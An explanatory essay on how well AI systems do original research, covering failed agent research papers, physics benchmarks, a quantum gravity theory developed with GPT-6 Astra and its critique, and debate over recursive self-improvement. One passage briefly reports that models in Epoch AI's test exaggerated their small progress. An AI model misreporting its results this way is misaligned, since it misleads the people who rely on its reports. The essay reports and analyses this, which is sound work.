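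An AI reviewer that saw only the agents' finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. This looks like a failure at the first stage of discovery, where one goes back and changes the question or its representation. Kirgis and colleagues call it a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of their co-authors prefer other diagnoses.

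Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The surveyed collaborators had also been too pessimistic about the engineering, so the study did not simply confirm expectations.

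The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limit applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable's 2% partly reflects that limit.

A larger test would need a less labour-intensive way to grade results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) sets agents follow-up questions to published papers, after the original authors confirm that they know of no published answer. GPT-6 Astra grades each submission four times, and a submission needs at least three favourable verdicts to pass. But nobody has shown that a model can grade open research well. The reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment correctly rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so it might have rejected good ones too.

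### Physics with an answer key

Models do far better on theoretical physics problems that people have already solved. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected results that physicists had worked out but never published. Each problem takes a leading specialist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the best models could solve about 60% in September and that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% by the time the set was complete. The score after rechecking was 49 out of 50, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Astra had found hidden errors in several of the human solutions. The average problem cost less than $3 in computing.

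These problems are close to mathematics because somebody had already stated them, the theory behind them was settled, and a physicist could redo the calculation. The gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured was also of this kind. Raju does not plan a second edition, because harder questions would have to be open research problems, which have no answer key. Huxiu's article says that physics is about six to twelve months behind mathematics, but also that deep questions in physics can't be checked by machine and that AI has made no generally recognised major discovery there.

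### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

In November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a quantum theory of gravity developed with help from GPT-6 Astra. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. When physicists turn it into a quantum theory in the usual way, by studying small ripples on a fixed background, they get infinities that they cannot remove. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts with a region of spacetime whose boundary consists of two light cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out. The construction has roughly three steps:

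1. Solve the equations that restrict which gravitational data can exist on the cones, while still working in the classical theory.
2. Turn the data that remain free into quantum quantities.
3. Join regions by summing over all the quantum states on their shared boundary.

The theory covers gravity without matter. Chandrasekaran checks it against several results that physicists already expect. The theory gives the standard formula for a black hole's entropy and a known correction to it, and it approximately recovers Einstein's equations in the right limit. It also gives a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons on a light cone, where the usual approximation gives infinity.

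A toy example shows how that last result is possible. When G = 0.01, the area under the curve 1/((1 + k)(1 + Gk)) for all k from 0 upwards is about 4.65. Setting G to 0 first, as an approximation, gives the curve 1/(1 + k), whose area is infinite, so the infinity comes from the approximation. A correct theory of gravity might behave like this, but so might many wrong ones.

It is hard to tell what Chandrasekaran, the paper's only author, contributed and what Astra did. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that the acknowledgements credit months of back-and-forth with Astra, about 400 million tokens (pieces of words), for several of the calculations and proofs, but they do not identify which ones. Chandrasekaran works at OpenAI, which supplied the computing. The missing record also makes it hard to judge the theory's match with a known black-hole formula,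 which is impressive if the theory led there by itself but much less so if the author and the model tried many versions until one matched.

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, finds the classical part of Chandrasekaran's paper sound but says the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory. One old difficulty is that the order in which position and momentum are multiplied matters in quantum physics but not in classical physics, so a single classical theory can lead to several quantum ones. Another is that solving the restrictions before the quantum step, as Chandrasekaran does, may give a different theory from imposing them afterward, and Oppenheim says the paper does not check whether it does.

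Oppenheim proposes three tests for any candidate theory, and thinks this one fails them all:

- **Entropy:** the theory should give a black hole's entropy by counting its microscopic states. The paper uses an older indirect argument, and its proof that a region has finitely many independent states assumes something close to the conclusion.
- **Symmetry:** the theory should keep general relativity's independence from the choice of coordinates. The paper imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
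- **Classical limit:** the theory should reduce to general relativity. The argument for this relies on an energy operator that the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory. By their count, the paper solves one, avoids seven, assumes away six and does not address the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of that count and works on a competing theory, but the three objections are specific enough for other physicists to settle.

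Oppenheim points out that physics has no equivalent of Lean, but much of this dispute is about mathematics. Someone could prove that the axioms are consistent, or construct the missing operator, and a computer could in principle check the proof. If all three tests came out well, Chandrasekaran would have a consistent quantum theory that looks like general relativity at large scales, but other consistent theories might do the same. Only an experiment that measures something they predict differently could show which one describes nature, and the paper doesn't offer one. A better prover would speed up the other steps but not the experiment.

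### Two readings of the record

People who have seen much of the same evidence disagree widely about what it implies for AI research. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). A major reason is that models improved so fast at mathematics, and one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

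Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. But Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody knows why. Patel also thinks many advances in AI come from persistence and from connecting known ideas, which models do well in mathematics. For example, Patel cites a friend's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas already known.

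This reply removes explanation as a bottleneck, but it still depends on a reliable check. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once.

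Epoch AI's result counts against Patel's argument because the models had a measure to improve but made little progress and exaggerated it. Patel could fairly answer that the results are already old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure. But the newer models in Epoch AI's test had already learned about SDPO, so their better scores cannot show that they would have invented it.

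Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel, who hosted him in the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. In this loop, AI improves the software that runs AI, and the better AI finds further improvements without many more chips or much new real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this would continue for long.

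The disagreement is about how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose the first round of improvements doubles efficiency, and each later round yields 70% as many doublings as the one before. The total is 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 doublings, so AI ends up roughly ten times as efficient. At 90%, the total is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. At 100% or more, there is no limit. AI's successes in mathematics provide very little evidence about this percentage, because a proof needs only more thinking, whereas testing a training method also uses up chips.

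Some evidence also counts against Erdil's view. The 2023 survey's date for a Millennium Prize problem was 2050, so a median of 2040 for something harder may repeat the same mistake. AI is already speeding up the work, too. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Someone who shares Erdil's view could reply that such tasks are only part of research. If they take up half the time and become twice as fast, the whole process speeds up by only a third.

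Neither forecast assumes that other sciences are like mathematics. Patel expects AI to reach those sciences indirectly, by first becoming good at improving itself. Chemistry and biology would then not need anything like Lean, but their experiments would be no faster. New concepts may take even longer to judge. Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, raises the possibility that finding out whether a conceptual breakthrough was right can take a century. A much better AI might need less evidence to recognise a breakthrough, but nobody has tested this yet.
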